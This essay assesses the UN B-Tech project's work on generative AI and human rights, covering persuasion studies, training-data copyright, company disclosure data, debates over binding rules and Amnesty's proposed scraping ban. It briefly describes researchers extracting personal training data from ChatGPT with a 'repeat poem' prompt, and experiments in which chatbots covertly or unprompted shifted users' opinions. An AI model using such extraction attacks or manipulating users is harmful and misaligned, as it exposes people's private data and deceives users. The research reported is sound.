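In 2023, B-Tech warned that generative AI might "unduly and invisibly" influence people's thoughts and opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this concern with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and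 then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily change people's politics without their noticing. It is less conclusive about how strong covert persuasion could be, because the chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and the experiment covered only one policy. One percentage point could also decide a close vote if a company did this to all its users.

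In open conversation, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers across four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot may also persuade without being instructed to. In the voice conversations described in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), participants' opinions shifted even when the researchers had given the model no such instructions, and the shift was larger among people who initially disagreed with it.

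Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that these results have not carried over to the real world. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla suggest this is because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. B-Tech's warning therefore holds up better for people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot than for hidden steering. But B-Tech also quotes the UN Human Rights Committee's view that freedom of thought permits no limitations whatsoever. On a strict reading, a company that secretly tuned its chatbot to change users' opinions would be acting wrongly even if it failed.

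The warning about training data has found more support. B-Tech wrote that training on protected works without the authors' consent can in itself harm their right to property. Anthropic has since agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). But a settlement is not a court ruling, and this one concerned pirated copies, whereas B-Tech's objection covers any protected work used without consent.

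In June 2025, two California judges found that AI companies had made fair use of copyrighted works, although one of them said such copying would often be illegal. Those rulings apply American copyright law, while B-Tech relies on the Universal Declaration, which protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their work. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respect rights goes beyond complying with national law, so a developer that wins in court may still have to explain why it used the works without their authors' permission.

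## Where others disagree, and what the evidence shows

Outsiders have mostly cited B-Tech's papers with approval or not mentioned them, and direct criticism is hard to find. The approach behind the papers, which relies on companies' own due diligence and a "smart mix" of rules, is much more disputed. Its critics disagree with it about whether companies' duties should be legally binding, whether the harm lies in how people use a product or in how a company made it, and whose knowledge an assessment should draw on.

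### Who has used the papers

Lazzaro led Fortune's AI newsletter with the taxonomy in June 2024 and wrote that its examples together made "a striking picture" of what was at stake. The article summarises the taxonomy without examining its evidence. Lazzaro singled out the warning that over-reliance on chatbots could limit children's development, one of the taxonomy's most weakly sourced examples. Lazzaro concluded that none of the harms is inevitable, because they depend on how people build and restrict the technology.

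BSR relied on the papers most heavily, but its 2025 assessment of the value chain sorted the risks into six categories instead of adopting the ten headings. None of the six was specifically for children's rights or public affairs. BSR also examined how each company in the chain might be connected to the risks. Its use of the papers is not an independent endorsement, since BSR helped produce them and B-Tech gave input on the assessment.

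The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) is a better test, although it comes from the same UN system. The Working Group, a panel of independent experts that promotes the Guiding Principles, cites the taxonomy in two footnotes. One supports the point that targeted advertising may affect freedom of thought. The other accompanies a proposal that people should be able to request human review of an AI decision, which a list of risks supports only loosely. The Working Group refers readers to B-Tech for the responsibilities of technology companies, because its report leaves out the development of AI and deals mainly with systems built for specific tasks. The taxonomy was a minor reference for the report, whose findings rest on consultations and more than 75 written submissions. Neither the Working Group nor Lazzaro names a company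 that changed a product because of the taxonomy.

Campaigners who want stricter rules say little about B-Tech. The digital rights group Access Now does not mention the project in its main essay on AI governance, nor does Amnesty International in its recommendations on generative AI. The groups may see nothing in the papers to oppose, or may not consider them important enough to answer.

### A sound framework that companies rarely apply

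At the July 2026 event in Geneva, the OECD took the position closest to B-Tech's. According to Research ICT Africa, the OECD argued that the Guiding Principles and related standards already give companies the due diligence structure they need, and that the problem is implementing and enforcing them consistently across countries. There is a good practical case for this, because a company that sells in thirty countries can follow one process in all of them, and a new framework would give companies that have barely started applying the existing standards a reason to wait.

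Data on company conduct support the OECD's diagnosis. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* covers what 200 large technology companies and other highly digitised firms had disclosed by 2025.

| What the company had made public | Companies, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Its AI principles | 77 |
| AI principles that include respect for human rights | 41 |
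| A commitment to a regional or international AI framework | 38 |
| An explanation of how it governs AI internally | 24 |
| Proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI systems | 0 |

Progress has also slowed. Nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Microsoft came closest to meeting the standard for impact assessments by commissioning a study of technologies licensed to law enforcement agencies.

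The zero in the last row measures only disclosure, so companies may have done the work without publishing it. BSR drew on several assessments of generative AI products that it had done for companies, all of which remain private. In replies summarised in Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), Microsoft wrote that an independent firm had assessed the full life cycle of its generative AI products between September 2024 and April 2025. Amazon wrote that it had assessed the operations and supply chains of its cloud business in 2025, but to Amnesty's knowledge it had not published the resulting plans.

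A private assessment may still lead a company to fix a product, but under the Guiding Principles, companies should both know and show that they respect human rights. The sample also includes chipmakers, a music service and a taxi app, so the figures represent the digital economy in general better than the few developers of foundation models.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights offers reasons for the gap. Many of the businesses it consulted were only beginning to identify the human rights effects of the AI they buy. The necessary expertise is often scattered across teams, and small firms adopt AI to cut costs, without any safeguards. Some companies also deny that the duty is theirs. Spain's data protection authority fined the national football league over biometric identification in stadiums, allegedly introduced without a data protection impact assessment. The league replied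 that it was not responsible for processing the data. By contrast, the clothing company H&M runs all its AI projects through a checklist and keeps reviewing the products after release, according to a submission the Working Group received.

The OECD is right that companies fail to apply the framework, but the figures cannot show why. The Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles fifteen years ago, and one obvious explanation is that companies can usually ignore them without penalty. The OECD's mention of enforcement points to the same explanation, because someone must have the power to enforce the Principles.

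### Voluntary or binding duties

Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, made a similar point at B-Tech's own summit in November 2023. Media Rights Agenda reported that Türk told participants the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines might not be enough on their own, and stressed the need for legal, regulatory and multilateral frameworks. In a speech that July, reposted by IHRO World, Türk said experience with social media had shown that companies' views are useful but that the rules should come from laws made through the full democratic process, since the technology will affect everyone. Türk also mentioned OHCHR's work with companies on guidance for generative AI in that speech, so the High Commissioner wanted both laws and company guidance from the beginning.

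Türk's demands have since become stronger. In November 2025, he supported the negotiations on a binding treaty on business and human rights and criticised governments that were rolling back due diligence laws, according to UN News' *UN rights chief*. In September 2026, he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Katanich (2026) reported in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* that he called for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits, and asked where the action was.

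Access Now agrees about the law but disagrees about which dangers matter. In 2024, its paper *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* compared the excitement over ChatGPT with 2018, when an earlier boom in machine learning produced many "toothless" ethics guidelines. The group wanted enforceable rules and dismissed talk of existential risk as a distraction that suits companies trying to avoid such rules. It accepts the Guiding Principles as a standard and asks companies to follow them. It also asks governments to fund more of OHCHR's work with AI developers.

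The clearest advantage of binding rules is that they can let a regulator stop a practice, a power that a company's voluntary due diligence gives no outsider. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights reports that in 2022 Denmark's data protection authority suspended the use of Chromebooks and Google Workspace in Helsingør's primary schools because nobody had dealt with the risk that personal data would pass to Google. The Working Group also wants to shift the burden of proof in cases of AI-related harm to businesses and public authorities. For example, an employer would have to show that its software did not discriminate against a rejected job applicant, who cannot see how the software works.

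Binding laws can still be weak. Access Now complains that the EU's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, largely lets each government decide how far to apply it to private companies. Sanchez-Graells, in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*, concluded from the Working Group's findings on both instruments that legislation has to be far more decisive. Governments can also repeal due diligence laws, as Türk's complaint about rollbacks shows.

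B-Tech can answer part of this from its own texts. The smart mix includes mandatory measures, and in September 2023 B-Tech asked for enforcement provisions to accompany regulation. It would probably add, though this is an inference, that a law must specify what it requires, and that the Guiding Principles provide that content. Amnesty's recommendations support this, because Amnesty wants states to require technology companies to carry out human rights due diligence.

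The remaining disagreement is that B-Tech lets each government decide how much to make binding, whereas Access Now wants enforceable rules everywhere. OHCHR, B-Tech's parent office, has been moving towards Access Now's position. During the negotiations on the AI Act, it sent the EU an open letter opposing a proposal to let companies decide for themselves that their systems were not high-risk. In its 2026 report on the life cycle of AI, it advised states to require impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in real use. According to the CADE Project, it also wants supervisors to have powers to investigate higher-risk uses and order audits. OHCHR still describes its advice on companies as a mix of regulation, supervision and incentives, but the mix now includes much more compulsion than B-Tech's 2023 wording required.

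### Harm in use or in design

Human rights due diligence assumes that a company can usually reduce a risk to an acceptable level. Amnesty International argues that with many chatbots and image generators, the violation happens before anyone uses them. It wants states to ban standalone generative AI, meaning products sold solely to generate content, if the developer built them using unlawful web scraping. Amnesty defines unlawful web scraping as the mass collection of training data from the web with no safeguards against taking personal data without consent. Its analysis covers models including those behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek.

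The argument begins with the right to privacy, which can protect even information people have shared publicly. As with limits on speech, any interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Amnesty considers indiscriminate mass surveillance never proportionate, and it compares scraping to filling a facial recognition database with strangers' photographs. On this view, safeguards added after scraping come too late. A filter may stop a chatbot from revealing someone's address, but the developer has still collected the address and trained the model on it.

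Amnesty also has evidence that filters fail. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal details from its training data by telling it to repeat the word "poem". In January 2024, Italy's data protection authority formally accused OpenAI of violating EU privacy law. OpenAI told Amnesty that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information about individuals, but Amnesty did not verify this.

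Scraping causes serious harm by B-Tech's own criteria. It affects a vast number of people, and it is hard to reverse because a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. Amnesty argues persuasively that the assessment has to start with the data.

The ban itself is harder to defend as drafted. Amnesty excludes products in which generation is an added feature, such as a word processor with an optional assistant. But that assistant may run on the same model as a chatbot, and if the violation took place in training, it should not matter which product the model is in. Amnesty also does not say how thoroughly a developer must remove personal data before scraping becomes lawful. If good filtering is enough, the ban amounts to a strict condition on training data, which developers could try to meet. If any personal data is too much, hardly any of today's large models would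 be allowed, and Amnesty would have to weigh the ban against the access to information people would lose. It points to small, specialised language models as an alternative, but these would not do everything people now use general chatbots for.

Judging from the Guiding Principles, B-Tech would probably reply that due diligence can already lead to a product's withdrawal, because the Principles require a company to stop activities that cause harm. But the company itself judges whether to withdraw the product, and few companies are likely to conclude that their main product should not exist.

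Other UN experts accept bans too, mostly on particular uses. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights wants states to prohibit practices such as mass surveillance, predictive policing, social scoring and real-time remote facial recognition. It criticises the AI Act because a user of a high-risk system can complete the required impact assessment without reaching any clearly defined red line. In 2026, OHCHR advised states to prohibit or refrain from specific uses whose risks they cannot effectively reduce.

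These bans depend on what a system does to people, while Amnesty's depends mainly on how the developer obtained the data. Amnesty's rule alone could outlaw a harmless poem generator while allowing a predictive policing system trained on lawfully collected records, though Amnesty campaigns against such police systems separately. Bans on uses, however, don't help people whose data was used to train a model that others use harmlessly.

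### Whose knowledge counts

A developer can assess an AI product thoroughly and still miss how it will affect people in another country. Panellists at the July 2026 event said that the AI products reaching African, Asian and Latin American markets are generally designed elsewhere, without specifications for local regulation, data or labour markets. Due diligence then becomes a compliance exercise that companies finish before the product arrives. Pria Chetty of Research ICT Africa argued that a product can meet every requirement where it was designed and "still fail the community that receives it".

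Chetty wants regulators in the receiving countries to do more with the powers they have. Data protection authorities should set clear limits on what companies may collect and for what purpose, and give communities workable ways to withdraw consent. Competition authorities should look at market entry and also at how a new AI product affects local jobs and productivity. Communications regulators also have a role, because they can help protect people whom uneven deployment of AI-based health or education services may harm.

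A case from Nigeria shows the kind of knowledge that can be missing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a register for emergency cash payments used automated criteria such as owning a mobile phone and having a bank account. The Working Group reports that this may have excluded people, and the poorest are the least likely to have either. This was a Nigerian public programme, so the gap in knowledge can be between officials and poor people in the same country as well as between countries, and a local regulator may not close it.

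The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says that most AI systems are trained mainly in English and are less accurate in other languages. The EU's AI Act can add to this inequality because it allows companies to export systems that are banned within the EU, so its bans do not protect buyers in Kenya, for example.

OHCHR accepts the general point. Peggy Hicks, one of its senior officials, said at Stanford in 2024 that the discussion could not be confined to Silicon Valley or the West (Ashar, *U.N. High Commissioner for Human Rights cautions against AI*). Two years later in New Delhi, Türk told UN News (2026) that there was "a huge issue of inequity" in AI. B-Tech's early contacts did not reflect this concern well. All twelve companies it listed in its Community of Practice in 2021 were headquartered in the United States or Europe. It has since consulted people working with start-ups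 in Asia, and the 2026 panel included speakers from Africa, Latin America and Japan.

B-Tech would probably reply to Chetty (again, this is an inference) that the Guiding Principles already require companies to consult the people they may affect and to repeat their assessments as conditions change. Local deployers would then supply the knowledge the developer lacks. Research ICT Africa seems to accept much of this. It describes B-Tech's resources as a guiding framework that extends its own, and hopes to contribute to the planned guide for product teams.

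The answer works only if the local buyer can get information from the developer and insist on changes. Governments have some leverage as customers. Rwanda, for example, plans procurement guidelines for public-sector AI and training for the officials who buy it. A Rwandan ministry could refuse to sign a contract until the supplier shows how well its system works in Kinyarwanda. But a small country that refuses a contract may lose more than the supplier does. The Working Group warns that only a few large businesses develop AI, which limits buyers' choices and can lock them into one supplier.
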